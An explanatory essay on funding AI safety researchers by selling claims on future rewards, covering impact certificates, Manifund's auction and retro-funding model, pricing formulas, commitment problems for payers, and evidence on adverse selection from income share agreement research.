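# Financing AI safety researchers through tradable claims on future rewards

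## What would be sold and how the money would reach the researcher

AI safety research studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Its technical core, alignment research, looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Foundations, individual donors and AI companies fund most safety research through grants and salaries, which they agree to before anyone knows how the work will turn out. A researcher who can get neither might raise money by selling a claim on future rewards, a contract that gives its holder a stated share of money the researcher may later receive for their work. The buyer pays now and collects that share if a prize committee or a foundation pays for the finished research years later. If nobody does, the buyer loses the money.

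Thomas Kwa, a safety researcher who has worked at the AI evaluator METR and at OpenAI, offered to sell a claim of this kind in the mid-2020s. Kwa had asked on the forum LessWrong what saving for retirement should mean if AI overtakes people at most work, since property rights might not survive the change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum, replied that if humanity came through safely, it would probably want to reward those who had helped. Kwa was doubtful and, as a bet, offered to sell Habryka shares in Kwa's future prizes if Habryka thought they would come to at least about 1% of the good Kwa did. Kwa admitted that the claim was loosely defined and doubted that buyer and seller would agree on a price, because even someone who believed in the prizes might have much better uses for the money at the time.

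### Three kinds of claim

The broadest claim a researcher could sell would cover all their income. Some students already use income share agreements (ISAs), in which they get money now in exchange for a fixed percentage of their later income for a set period. Usually they owe nothing if their income is below a set floor, and the total they pay is capped. A researcher who took $30,000 for 5% of ten years' income, and then earned $120,000 a year, would pay back $60,000 unless a cap stopped the payments sooner. Because the investor is paid from any income, they could profit even if the research failed and the researcher took a well-paid job in an unrelated field.

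A claim can also cover only one project. An impact certificate pays its holder if a funder later buys the good that the project achieved. *Impact Shares For Speculative Projects* (2022), an essay by a founder looking for money, traces the idea to Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who pitched it as taking payment to "metaphorically erase your impact", so that the credit passes from the seller to the buyer. Ben Hoffman later narrowed the sale to the funder's part of the credit. The founder still found certificates a poor fit, because the people then trying to launch them had in mind applicants who were unknown to funders and had tightly defined projects. The founder had roughly the opposite problem and wanted something closer to startup equity, a percentage of the credit for the project that the holder could later resell. Plenty of early alignment work is also hard to define in advance, since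 researchers often can't say at the outset what will result from it.

Manifund, an American charity that runs a funding platform, has since extended the equity idea to whole organisations. Its 2026 proposal, *impact markets made concrete*, treats each donation to an AI safety nonprofit as a purchase of "impact equity". In its example, a fictional Widget Research Institute raises $1 million in its first year in exchange for 20% of its equity, which implies a valuation of $5 million. The next year a new donor gives $1.5 million for a sixth of the equity, which raises the valuation to $9 million. The first-year donors' share is diluted to a sixth, worth $1.5 million on paper. Readers of the proposal objected that such a valuation measures how well one funder guessed what other funders would do. Manifund answered that the valuation is still a useful signal, because large funders consider impact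 when they decide what to give. That is true, but the scheme never requires anyone to pay for results. This may be why Kwa thought shares of prizes were better than impact equity, since a prize does pay out money.

Kwa's own offer covered rewards that might come after advanced AI has arrived safely. A claim on these rewards pays only if the transition goes well, someone still honours the contract, and the people or institutions then in charge choose to reward past work. Whether they would is an open question. If the claim does pay, the world will probably be rich, and the buyer may already have more than they can use. Investors would normally want a steep discount on an asset that pays only when they least need the money.

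### The path of the money

Of these, the project certificate has the most fully worked-out payment process. Manifund's *Impact certificates*, a guide for users of its platform, explains the process with an invented example. A research team asks for $5,000 to build a forecasting model to help prevent pandemics. An investor called Ivan offers $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000, which buys him half of the certificates, and other investors provide the rest of the money. The team receives the money and does the work. Three months later, the model has predicted the course of a coming pandemic well enough for hospitals to act on it.

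A retro funder then steps in, meaning a donor, foundation or prize committee that pays for work after judging its results. The fictional Good Foundation values the project at $18,000 and offers to buy all the certificates. Ivan sells his half for $9,000, a profit of $6,000.

The researchers' total income depends on how much they sold. If the other investors put in just enough to reach the $5,000 minimum, the team keeps a sixth of the certificates, and the foundation's offer brings them another $3,000. If outsiders bought all the certificates, the team received $6,000 at the start and gets none of the foundation's $18,000.

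The $6,000 valuation comes out of an auction. Manifund ranks the bids from the highest valuation to the lowest and fills them until the shares run out, and every successful bidder pays the lowest successful price. Suppose that the pandemic team attracts these bids:

| Bid | At a valuation of | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | Succeeds, at a $6,000 valuation |
| $3,000 | $8,000 | Succeeds, at a $6,000 valuation |
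| $2,000 | $6,000 | Succeeds, at a $6,000 valuation |
| $3,000 | $5,000 | Fails |

The first three bids total $6,000, which is the price of the whole project at the third bidder's valuation, so nothing is left for the fourth. If the team had received only $5,000 in bids, all at a $10,000 valuation, the investors would own half the project and the other half would go on sale at the same price. If the only bids were two of $2,000 each, they would fall short of the minimum and the project would not go ahead. Once a project is funded, investors can trade their shares with each other on a secondary market, where claims are traded after their first sale.

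For legal reasons, Manifund's investors can only give their gains to charity, so Ivan must donate his $6,000 profit. A market with this rule can attract people who already planned to give the money away, but it offers little to someone investing their savings.

In *what happened to impact markets*, a 2026 retrospective on small trials that hadn't succeeded, Manifund suggests that founders could simply set up an ordinary company, or a public benefit corporation, whose charter adds a social purpose to the pursuit of profit. A small funder would buy stock in it. A large one would later pay the company a prize for good work, or invest at a higher valuation and let the early holders sell their shares. The money would follow the same path as in Ivan's case, and company law already settles most disputes over who gets what. But much of the best-known safety work happens inside nonprofits, which have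 no stock to sell, and a lone researcher planning nine months of work may not want to run a company.

### What a claim is worth

By whichever route the money travels, the buyer has to decide what to pay. The basic calculation is short:

price = share sold × reward if successful × chance of success × chance the payer pays ÷ (1 + required return)^years

The chance that the payer pays assumes the project has succeeded. The required return is the yearly gain the buyer would need to choose this claim over their next-best use of the money. It shouldn't include an extra allowance for ordinary failure, because the two probabilities already account for it.

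Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of producing work that merits a $500,000 prize in four years, and the prize committee has a 50% chance of paying for such work. The expected payout is $500,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = $25,000. An investor who wants a 20% annual return would pay about $12,000 for the whole claim ($25,000 / 1.2^4), or about $2,400 for a fifth of it.

The $12,000 is not much to live on. To raise $100,000 at the same odds, the researcher would have to sell an entire reward of about $4.1 million. If the prize were ten years away instead of four, the price would fall to $4,000. A binding promise from the committee would raise the chance of payment from a half to one, doubling the price to $24,000. Doubling the researcher's chance of success would have the same effect on the price.

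Kwa's doubt about the trade also becomes easier to pin down. Buyer and seller can each value the claim using their own numbers, and they can agree on a price only if the buyer's value is higher. For illustration, a claim might pay $1 million in fifteen years. The seller sees a 10% chance that the money will ever arrive, while the buyer is more confident that future people will pay and puts the chance at 50%. If both require a return of 15% a year, the claim is worth about $12,000 to the seller and $61,000 to the buyer, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But if the buyer requires 30%, because shares in AI companies or urgent safety work look that attractive, the claim is worth less than $10,000 to the buyer and there is no deal. If the seller is also short of cash and discounts at 30%, the two can trade again, but only at a price between about $2,000 and $10,000, most of which could go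 to legal fees.

So far the odds have been fixed and known to both sides, but either assumption could be wrong. Sellers who privately expect low rewards are the most eager to sell, so buyers get worse claims than average, a problem called adverse selection. A researcher who privately knows that a project has stalled will gladly take $12,000 for the claim above, while one who is close to a result will keep it. Selling part of a reward also gives the researcher less reason to earn it, a problem called moral hazard. Someone who has sold 80% of a $500,000 prize would get only $100,000 for winning it.

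### What a market would add to grants

Selling claims on future rewards is more complicated than making a grant, but one argument for it is that it lets underfunded teams compete for prizes. A prize rewards results but is paid at the end, so only people who can support themselves until then can compete for it. Saul Munn's *explaining impact markets* describes how "wonderfully capable but horribly underfunded" teams could trade part of their possible winnings for money at the start. Investors already fund companies this way in AI and quantum computing, where the barriers to entry are high and the eventual payoff may be large.

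The money could also reach work that grantmakers doubt. Suppose a $50,000 project would be worth $150,000 to a foundation if it succeeded. The foundation's staff give it a one in ten chance, so they value it at $15,000 and turn it down. An investor who knows the subject better gives it a one in two chance and values it at $75,000, before allowing for the wait to be paid. With only grants, the investor would have to give away $50,000 to fund the project. With certificates, the investor can back it as an investment, and the foundation can buy the result if it succeeds, without having to be persuaded in advance.

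In principle, the foundation's own job also becomes easier. Manifund quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten, which argues that a retroactive funder only has to work out which projects succeeded, and that it's obvious penicillin did and flying cars didn't. Success is harder to judge in alignment research, because a method that controls today's AI systems may or may not work on much stronger ones, and a funder who wants to be sure might wait a long time.

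Selling claims to investors also moves the risk of failure to them. Suppose a foundation pays for five projects at $20,000 each and one works. It has spent $100,000 on that success. If investors fund the five instead, they bear the four failures, and the foundation pays only for the project that worked. But the investors want a return. At 20% a year for two years, they need $144,000 from the one success, which is more than the grants would have cost the foundation, even counting the 5% a year it could earn by holding the money until then. If the investors are better at picking projects and one in three succeeds, they need only $86,400, and the foundation comes out ahead. So moving the risk to investors doesn't save money by itself. The foundation gains if the investors know something it doesn't, if they accept a low return because they care about the cause, or if checking results costs it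 much less than checking proposals.

Manifund's case for a market relies heavily on the first of these. *impact markets made concrete* argues that funders now tend to hold back from good opportunities in the hope that another funder will pay. It argues that a market would give them a reason to move first, and would also put more capital in the hands of funders who had chosen well. In Manifund's demonstration, the $343,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2022 to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, would now be worth over $4 million. That figure comes from applying a standard schedule of equity sales to old donation records, and no real trading has taken place.

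### Three older markets

Three existing markets for shares of uncertain future money give some idea of how claims on researchers' rewards would behave. Income share agreements are the nearest match for a claim on all later earnings. In both, an investor funds one person and has to worry about who signs up and how hard they work afterwards. But a graduate earns wages every month, which investors can verify from payslips and tax returns, while a researcher might win a prize once in a career or never.

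In litigation funding, an outsider pays for a lawsuit in return for part of any award, and loses the money if the case fails. This is much like a project certificate, since both fund a single effort whose large, uncertain payoff is years away and whose seller can't afford to get there alone. The main difference is that a court can order a losing defendant to pay, while a foundation that admires a piece of alignment research doesn't have to pay its author unless it has signed an agreement to do so.

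Earnings securitisation means bundling rights to people's future income and selling interests in the bundle to investors. Pooling ought to suit research, where one project in ten might bring in nearly all the reward, because an investor who holds a hundred claims doesn't need to know which projects will succeed. But buyers of a musician's catalogue can estimate the next year's income from years of royalty statements, and research claims have no such record. The claims may also depend on the same one or two foundations for payment. Pooling them would then spread the risk that a project fails but barely reduce the risk that nobody pays.

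## Who would pay the future reward

The value of a claim on future rewards depends entirely on how much money the final payer will provide. Investors can trade the claim among themselves at any price, but their trading brings in no outside money. If buyers come to doubt that anyone will pay the reward, the price falls immediately, even if the research is good.

### The commitment problem

A payer decides whether to pay the reward after the work is done. Manifund's fictional Good Foundation offers $18,000 for a pandemic model that hospitals are already using. If the foundation kept the money, the hospitals would still have the model, and it could spend the $18,000 on something new. Economists call this problem, in which someone can have good reason to break a promise that was worth making, time inconsistency. Investors can foresee it, so a promise alone shouldn't persuade them to buy.

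A contract makes payment more likely because a court can enforce it. Reputation also helps if the payer will need investors to trust it again. Without either, investors have to hope the payer believes that good work deserves payment even when paying brings no further benefit.

Reputation gives a funder a reason to pay only while it expects to need that reputation later. Suppose a foundation pays $1 million a year for past work, and the prospect of that money leads to research that the foundation values at $1.5 million a year. If it stops paying, it saves $1 million once and loses a net gain of $500,000 in every later year. If the programme has a 90% chance each year of running for another, the expected loss is $4.5 million, so the foundation should pay. At 60%, the expected loss is only $750,000, and the foundation does better by not paying. The break-even chance is two-thirds, which is the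 payment divided by the value of the research. A foundation that plans to spend everything before advanced AI arrives will reach a last year, in which its reputation gives it no reason to pay.

### Contracts for measured results

Governments have used contracts to solve this problem for some social programmes. In a social impact bond, investors pay a charity to run a programme, and a government or foundation signs a contract to repay them with a return if the programme meets agreed targets. The first began in 2010 at Peterborough prison in England, where 17 investors put up £5 million to help men leaving short sentences avoid reoffending. The Ministry of Justice and the Big Lottery Fund agreed to pay if reconvictions fell by at least 7.5% overall against a comparison group. The ministry then reorganised probation nationally and cut the scheme short, but reconvictions had fallen by 9%, and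 in 2017 the investors got their money back plus about 3% a year. Someone investing in research would want a contract that, like this one, is honoured even after the payer changes policy.

The contract can also protect the payer. Goldman Sachs lent $7.2 million for a therapy programme for teenage inmates at Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex. Evaluators found no fall in reoffending, so the city paid nothing. Bloomberg Philanthropies had guaranteed $6 million of the loan, so Goldman lost $1.2 million. The bank wanted that guarantee even though the city government was contractually bound to pay if the programme succeeded.

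By the mid-2020s there were only roughly 300 impact bonds worldwide, and investors had put less than $1 billion into them in total. Most of those with published results have repaid their investors, though few had a randomised control group, and the negotiators may have chosen targets they expected to meet. The bonds are slow to arrange. The Peterborough bond took its organisers, by their own estimate, about two and a half person-years of work and 300 hours of legal and tax advice. These costs don't shrink much for smaller projects. A $200,000 bill for lawyers and evaluators would be 4% of the budget of a $5 million programme but four times the budget of a $50,000 research project.

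For alignment research, the harder part would be defining the target. Courts keep records of reconvictions, so both sides can check them. A contract could easily pay for an output, such as a published paper, and perhaps for an outcome, such as a method that reaches a set score on a test. But a safety funder wants a lower chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows how to measure that. A more exact definition of success makes it harder for the payer to avoid paying, but it may also make it easier for a researcher to hit the target without making anyone safer. Donors have made large binding commitments where the product is easy to count. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying doses of pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries.

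### Prizes and expressions of interest

An announced prize is usually a weaker promise, because judges decide whether anyone has won. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison's marine watch did well on its first trial in 1761–62, but the judges doubted the result, asked for more tests, and in 1765 paid only half the prize. Parliament gave Harrison most of the rest in 1773, when he was 80. Anyone who had bought a share of the prize would have waited more than a decade after the first trial for that later payment.

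A worse case in AI safety was the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it promised $500,000 for published analysis that changed its views on AI by a set amount. For example, the fund saw a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive by 2043. It would pay for an argument that moved this figure to 10% or 45%. The thresholds were exact, but they applied to the fund's own opinion, which no investor could check. FTX went bankrupt that November, while the contest was still open, and the Future Fund shut down.

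A signed contract would have given the winners little protection, since they would have joined the other creditors. The risk may also continue after the money arrives. Effective Ventures, a charity that had received FTX money, later agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes, and Manifund let authors sell shares of their possible winnings. Open Philanthropy wasn't a formal partner in the sale, but it confirmed to Manifund that authors could sell these shares. The permission was useful because a payer who objected to such sales could disqualify the seller. It gave investors no extra assurance that the prizes would be paid, but Open Philanthropy paid the full sum later that year.

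A foundation that says it may buy certificates has promised less than either of these. Manifund, for a funding round run with the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), listed as retro funders the following year's ACX Grants and four established funds, among them the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Together they gave away roughly $5–33 million a year, but that included giving to causes such as animal welfare, and investors had to guess how much would go to finished projects that the funds hadn't chosen themselves.

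Several possible payers are still better than one. If each of five funders has an independent 20% chance of buying a project, the chance that at least one will buy it is 67% (1 − 0.8^5). But AI safety funders often consult the same experts and sometimes depend on the same donors. If they all make the same decision, the chance is only 20%.

### Rewards after advanced AI

In the exchange that led to Thomas Kwa's sale offer, the payer would be a society that had come safely through the arrival of advanced AI, though it has made no promise to pay. Oliver Habryka expected such a society to give rewards and planned to contribute some of any personal resources to them. Habryka wasn't worried about keeping records, since a superintelligent humanity should be very good at working out who had done what.

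Kwa thought history was evidence against this, and posted a list of examples drafted by the AI model Claude. Darwin, Curie and Tesla got statues and had prizes named after them, but their descendants get no continuing payments. Jefferson died in debt. Abolitionists and suffragettes mostly received recognition rather than money, and it came late. Holocaust survivors and interned Japanese Americans did get money, but as compensation for a wrong, and only after long political struggles.

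Another commenter replied that victorious generals have often received wealth and titles. That's true, but generals have had trouble collecting too. After the Duke of Marlborough beat the French at Blenheim in 1704, Queen Anne gave him an estate, and the Crown began paying for a palace on it, though nobody ever put in writing how much the Crown would spend. By 1712 he was out of favour and the Treasury had stopped paying the builders.

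Habryka conceded that money is rarer than honours, but thought people's instincts about rewarding status would carry over. Habryka argued that most workplaces at least claim to reward good work after the fact, and that a boss who refused because it was a one-off would seem mildly sociopathic. Kwa answered that employers keep such promises because they would otherwise lose their reputation, so the case isn't really a one-off. Kwa said the future reward would be comparable if the US government had already announced that it would award galaxies for great impact. A third participant said they knew of no workplace that rewards people for past work after they have left.

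Habryka then pointed to games with a known last round. A player who cares only about their own payoff will cheat in the last round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. The other player expects this and cheats in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so nobody cooperates. Real people mostly don't behave like this, which suggested to Habryka that they think cheating is wrong even when they could get away with it. Kwa thought people had learned this norm because being trustworthy is useful, and saw no reason for it to extend to paying strangers from the past.

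This reflected a disagreement about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. In causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what its action will cause. A payment in 2050 can't cause research in 2026, so the wish to encourage that research gives a CDT agent no reason to pay. Rival theories, such as functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), have the agent choose the best general policy, given that others may have predicted it. The usual illustration is a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver who is good at reading people will give a lift only to someone who will pay on reaching town. Paying gains the traveller nothing once they are in town, but a traveller who wouldn't pay never gets the lift. A future society is in the same position as the traveller if today's researchers can predict whether it will reward them.

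Kwa doubted that this would produce rewards, because most people don't hold such a theory and the incentive would work only if payers and researchers both believed in it as firmly as they believe in property rights. Habryka replied that causal decision theory is mistaken, and that much smarter people in the future are as unlikely to accept it as to reject evolution.

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, thought this far too confident. Intelligent people aren't necessarily good at philosophy, and nobody has formalised FDT or UDT well enough to calculate what they imply here. Even if CDT is wrong, the right theory might imply that paying people afterwards gives practically no incentive to anyone alive before superintelligence. Dai has also guessed that there is very little "logical correlation" between humans, meaning that one person's reasoning rarely mirrors another's closely enough for these theories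 to differ from CDT in practice. A researcher in 2026 who is guessing what a superintelligent society will decide also has nothing comparable to the traveller's face, which the driver in the desert can study.

Habryka accepted that Dai could be right but thought it unlikely. Overall, Habryka saw about a 70% chance that future civilisations will spend "a decent amount of resources" on retroactive incentives if the transition goes well. Kwa wanted to see some sign of this now, such as an AI company or government at least mentioning the idea of paying one part in 100 million of humanity's future resources for each "microdoom" (a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe) averted. At that rate, someone who turned certain doom into certain safety would have averted a million microdooms and would get 1% of those resources. Kwa knew of no company or state that had ever suggested this.

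An investor can't price a claim directly from the 70%, because that figure concerns total spending on rewards in a good future, not one researcher's share of it. The future society may also have no interest in honouring the contract of sale. Habryka, quoted in *Dos Capital*, an essay on wealth after superintelligence, doubts that property ownership will survive changes of this size. Simon Lermen argues in *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) that even an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived. So the future society might reward the researcher generously and ignore the investor. Or it might conclude that the investor's money had helped and reward the investor directly, which would make the contract unnecessary.

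Suppose an investor gives the transition a 50% chance of going well, accepts Habryka's 70%, and estimates a 20% chance that the reward for a successful project would reach whoever holds the claim. The chance of payment is then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 7%. A sceptic like Kwa could easily get 1% or less.

### How the price falls

The price of a claim is proportional to the chance that the reward will be paid if the work merits it. This table uses the earlier example of a researcher with a 10% chance of producing work that merits a $500,000 reward in four years, and an investor who wants a return of 20% a year. The payers listed only illustrate how strong a promise might justify each figure.

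| Chance of payment | A payer who might fit | Price of the whole claim | Reward needed to raise $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Has signed a contract and set the money aside | $21,700 | $2.3 million |
| 0.5 | Has announced a prize but can reject every entry | $12,100 | $4.1 million |
| 0.2 | Says it may buy good projects | $4,800 | $10.4 million |
| 0.07 | A future society, on the optimistic figures above | $1,700 | $29.6 million |
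| 0.01 | A future society, to a sceptic | $240 | $207 million |

The last two rows are too generous, since a future society would probably pay later than year four. If the reward came in year 15, the sceptic would pay about $32, less than the cost of writing the contract. Only a huge reward could make the trade worthwhile. Kwa's suggested rate would be large enough, since one part in 100 million of the reachable universe is probably dozens of galaxies. But it's hard to say what dozens of galaxies are worth to an investor today, and most people would probably not give up much of their savings for a 1% chance of them.

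### Chains of retro funders

Delay is a problem even when the payer is reliable, because the payer learns more by waiting while the investor loses money. *Chaining Retroactive Funders*, a proposal from Impact Markets, a startup that was building such a market, uses a scientific paper as an example. Within about three years, it's usually clear whether the researchers finished the paper and whether anyone read it. Most of its value is clear after ten years, and by fifteen, experts have largely stopped changing their minds about it. A payer would like to wait ten years, but an investor who could earn 30% a year elsewhere would then want almost 14 times their stake.

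A payer can't usually offer that much. In one of the proposal's examples, a project costs $1 million and the funder gives it a 10% chance of success. The funder would expect one success from every ten such grants, so it should pay at most $10 million for a project that has already succeeded. An investor who puts the chance at 20% expects to get back $2 million for each $1 million spent. If the investor could earn 30% a year elsewhere, that return is worth waiting only 2.6 years for. Impact Markets calculates eight to nine years from similar assumptions, but this looks like a mistake. Its formula compares the profit on one success with the growth of a single seed investment, although the investor would expect to fund five projects for each success. To pay within 2.6 years, the funder would have to buy soon after publication, when it can see whether other researchers like the paper but not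 whether the paper made AI any safer.

If a project is almost sure to work, the funder and an investor may not be able to agree on a deal at any date. A funder who thinks a $1 million project is 99% likely to succeed will pay a premium of only about $10,000 to avoid the risk. An investor who wants at least 10% a year would ask for $100,000.

Impact Markets proposed a chain of buyers to deal with the wait. An early retro funder buys the certificate once the work is out, holds it for some years, and sells it to a later retro funder with a longer horizon. The last buyer might be a company founder who has made a binding promise to spend part of any fortune they make on certificates from retro funders they trust. In the proposal's example, makers of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, could promise to spend part of the money they raise by going public on certificates for research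 that had helped the industry. Such a promise costs a startup little because it has to pay only if it becomes rich.

A chain of buyers could raise the price an investor would pay today. Suppose a final payer has a 50% chance of paying $1 million for successful work in ten years, and the project has a 20% chance of success. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year and has to hold the claim for all ten years would pay about $16,000. If a charitable foundation that accepts 5% a year were willing to buy the claim in year five if the project had succeeded, it would pay about $392,000, and the investor would then pay about $31,500 today. The whole gain comes from the foundation accepting a lower return, so if it also wanted 20% a year, the investor's price would fall back to $16,000. Without a final payer, the foundation could not expect to be repaid and would buy only if it thought the work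 deserved the money.

Each buyer also has to pay enough to cover the seller's losses on projects that failed. If one in five fails, the proposal suggests that the next funder might pay 120% of the previous price for the others. The seller would then get back only 96% of what they had spent (0.8 × 1.2), before any interest, and would need 125% to break even.

One of the startup's founders later described a version that pays out in stages as humanity survives. One payment might come if people are still alive in a year, another if they survive the arrival of AGI, and a third if they are still alive a year after that. The payer would owe nothing in the worst futures, when money would be useless anyway. But survival doesn't show whose work helped, so someone would still have to judge each project.

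The founders tried for about two years to set up such a system. Some people who gave out grants on the Future Fund's behalf were interested in buying, but after FTX collapsed the founders couldn't find any retro funders. The startup had also received a grant through the same programme. Everyone in the proposed chain seems to have depended on the same fortune, and other AI safety funders were soon busy deciding which of the Future Fund's stranded grantees to rescue.

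### The money available in late 2026

AI safety has much richer potential backers now. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, still provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype, provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. The largest newer sums come from AI companies. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake then worth about $130 billion. The co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Little of this money is set aside for alignment research, but a tiny fraction of it could pay for a large programme of retrospective purchases.

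So far these donors mostly choose people and projects in advance. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, listed a year's donations while considering whether to take part in a round for donating OpenAI shares. He made one of the grants largely out of respect for Habryka's thinking and judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched part of it, and had promised to keep partly matching gifts to Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, until the end of March 2026. So at least one large safety funder is willing to make a public promise with conditions and a deadline, although it made this one to people who would donate before the work was done.

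*donychristie's Shortform*, by a co-founder of Impact Markets, proposes that a foundation with $180 billion make payment for results its largest activity wherever it can specify the results well enough. The foundation would spend little for the first two or three years while it built the forecasting and auditing systems. This is an outsider's suggestion, and neither the OpenAI Foundation nor any of the other large funders appears to have committed to buying finished safety research on stated terms.

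These funders could make a binding commitment without spending much more on prizes. Suppose a foundation already expects to spend about $10 million rewarding past work. It could put the money in escrow with a third party and name outside judges and a payment date. If that raised investors' estimate of the chance of payment from 0.2 to 0.9, every eligible claim would sell for four and a half times as much. But the foundation couldn't use the money for anything else until the payment date, which is a serious drawback if it thinks the next few years will decide how AI turns out.

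Outside judges would also matter because a foundation whose wealth is mostly shares in an AI company would have a conflict of interest in judging research that shows the company's models are unsafe. The foundation's ability to pay would also depend on the value of those shares, unless it sold some and set the cash aside. If AI stocks crashed, many of the new payers could run out of money at the same time, much as the Future Fund's grantmakers did in 2022.

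## Which researchers would sell

Investors could lose money even if the payer were certain to honour every reward, because the researchers who choose to sell may be those with the weakest claims. Suppose three researchers offer claims that look the same from outside. The claims would be worth $20,000, $40,000 and $90,000 to a fully informed investor, and each researcher knows the value of their own. An investor who can't tell the claims apart offers the average, $50,000, for each.

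If nobody will sell for less than full value, the researcher with the $90,000 claim refuses. The two remaining claims are worth $30,000 on average, so the investor cuts the offer to $30,000. The researcher with the $40,000 claim then refuses too, and the offer falls to $20,000, which only the third researcher accepts. Economists call this unravelling.

Most people would accept less than full value, because cash now is safer than a prize they may never win. If each researcher accepts 70%, their minimum prices are $14,000, $28,000 and $63,000. The best researcher would still refuse an offer of $50,000, but at $30,000 the other two would both sell and the investor would break even. The researcher whose claim is worth $40,000 would give up $10,000 of value for the safety of cash, and the weakest researcher would gain it. The market would survive but lose the researcher investors would most like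 to fund. All three would sell at $50,000 only if the best researcher accepted about 56% of full value.

A figure of 70% is plausible for someone short of cash. If a seller discounts future money at 30% a year and the investor requires a 20% annual return, a payment due in four years is worth 73% as much to the seller as to the investor, even before the seller allows for risk.

### What students know about their own prospects

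The best measurements of this problem come from research on students. *Opportunity Unraveled* (Herbst and Hendren, 2024) examines whether unravelling explains why Americans borrow for college, while almost nobody will buy a share of a student's later earnings.

Their test compares two curves. The willingness-to-accept curve gives the lowest price each student would take today for a claim on their earnings. The average-value curve gives the average worth of the claims held by that student and by everyone who would accept less, since an investor who offers that price will get all of them. Investors can break even only if the average value is at least as high as the willingness to accept for some student. In the example above, a trade is possible at the middle researcher's lowest price of $28,000, where the average value is $30,000, but not at the best researcher's lowest price of $63,000, where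 the average value is $50,000.

Investors can lose money if sellers are good at predicting their own earnings. In a hypothetical example from Herbst and Hendren's 2023 manuscript, students privately expect salaries spread evenly between $20,000 and $80,000. The median student expects $50,000 and would sell a claim on it for $30,000. The students who would accept that price expect $35,000 on average, so the investor makes an average of $5,000 per claim. If students can predict their salaries better, so that their expectations range from zero to $100,000, the lower half expect only $25,000 on average, and an investor making the same offer loses an average of $5,000 per claim.

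To find out which case is closer to the truth, Herbst and Hendren used a US government survey of about 20,000 first-year students, which asked them in 2012 what they expected to earn and recorded their actual pay in 2017. On average the students expected about $56,600, but those who had jobs in 2017 earned about $32,700. Some may have been thinking of their pay in middle age. Their expectations still helped predict their pay, since among students with similar courses and colleges, those who had named a 10% higher salary went on to earn about 0.8% more.

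A survey answer is a poor measure of what someone believes, so Herbst and Hendren also looked up what recent graduates earned in the occupation each student expected to enter. A student who exaggerates their future salary, or rounds it to $50,000, won't necessarily make a matching error when naming an occupation. By comparing both measures with actual pay, Herbst and Hendren estimated that students had foreseen about 40% of the variation in pay, after allowing for what an investor could learn from the student's course and college. The students hadn't foreseen the other 60% either, so they would pay to insure against it.

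The median student could expect to earn $20,397 in 2017, counting the chance of having no job. Students whose prospects were the same or worse earned $12,471 on average. An investor would therefore have to pay the median student as if they would earn $12,471, so the student would repay $1.64 in expected value for each $1 raised (20,397 / 12,471). Using a standard assumption about how much people dislike risk, Herbst and Hendren estimated that this student would agree to repay at most $1.20. They found the same kind of gap at every level of expected earnings, so no price would both attract students and let investors break even.

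The $1.64 is the same in the 2024 article and in Herbst and Hendren's 2021 working paper, but some other estimates changed. The working paper estimated that students could foresee about half of the variation in pay. For a loan that only graduates repay, the cost of raising $1 fell from $1.76 in the working paper to $1.67 in the 2023 manuscript. For a loan that lets off borrowers in financial trouble, it fell from $1.87 to about $1.39, after Herbst and Hendren changed the definition of trouble from late payments to default. One passage in the working paper's introduction puts the willingness-to-accept curve below the average-value curve, which would mean that the markets work. This is evidently a slip, since the rest of the paper argues the opposite.

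None of these students was offered a real contract, so the result depends on a model of what they would have accepted. It also covers pay in only one year, soon after college. Herbst and Hendren acknowledge that legal uncertainty or confusion may have helped keep investors away.

### Purdue and Yale

Purdue University in Indiana offered students real contracts, and the students with the worst prospects were not obviously the most eager to sign. Mumford (2020), in *Student Selection into an Income Share Agreement*, studied the first two years of the programme, when students could learn the terms only by applying. Those who declined had therefore seriously considered the deal and rejected it at the stated price. Students accepted 442 of the 860 offers and declined 418. The offers went to 767 people, as some applied in both years.

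Those who signed had slightly better grades than those who didn't, almost identical SAT scores, and no more aversion to risk or debt. Their parents had lower incomes and seemed less willing to take on debt for them. The usual alternative was a loan in a parent's name, and Mumford calculated that more than 90% of applicants would pay less in total with that loan. Many of those who signed were therefore either paying for insurance or had parents who wouldn't borrow.

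Mumford did find some selection by subject. Purdue set its prices by groups of majors, and students in the worse-paid majors of a group were more likely to sign, by about six percentage points for a $10,000 difference in average starting pay. Purdue could have reduced this by using narrower groups. Mumford thought that varying the price by subject and leaving out first-year students had kept selection low, and warned that many other programmes would probably have more of it.

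Students who had signed started on salaries about $4,750 lower than those of similar graduates in the same major. On Purdue's average terms, that would cost the university about $240 a year per student. Mumford attributes the gap mainly to moral hazard, but Herbst and Hendren (2021) suggest that it may be due to adverse selection instead.

Both explanations are consistent with the same earnings data. One graduate may have planned all along to take a modest job near home, and signed because a share of a modest salary would cost little. Another may have planned to take the highest offer, signed, and then settled for shorter hours because the university would bear part of the loss. Mumford's argument relies on the two groups having looked similar before they signed. But Herbst and Hendren found that students' expectations still predicted their pay after accounting for school grades and test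 scores, so two groups with equal SAT scores could easily differ in what they privately expected.

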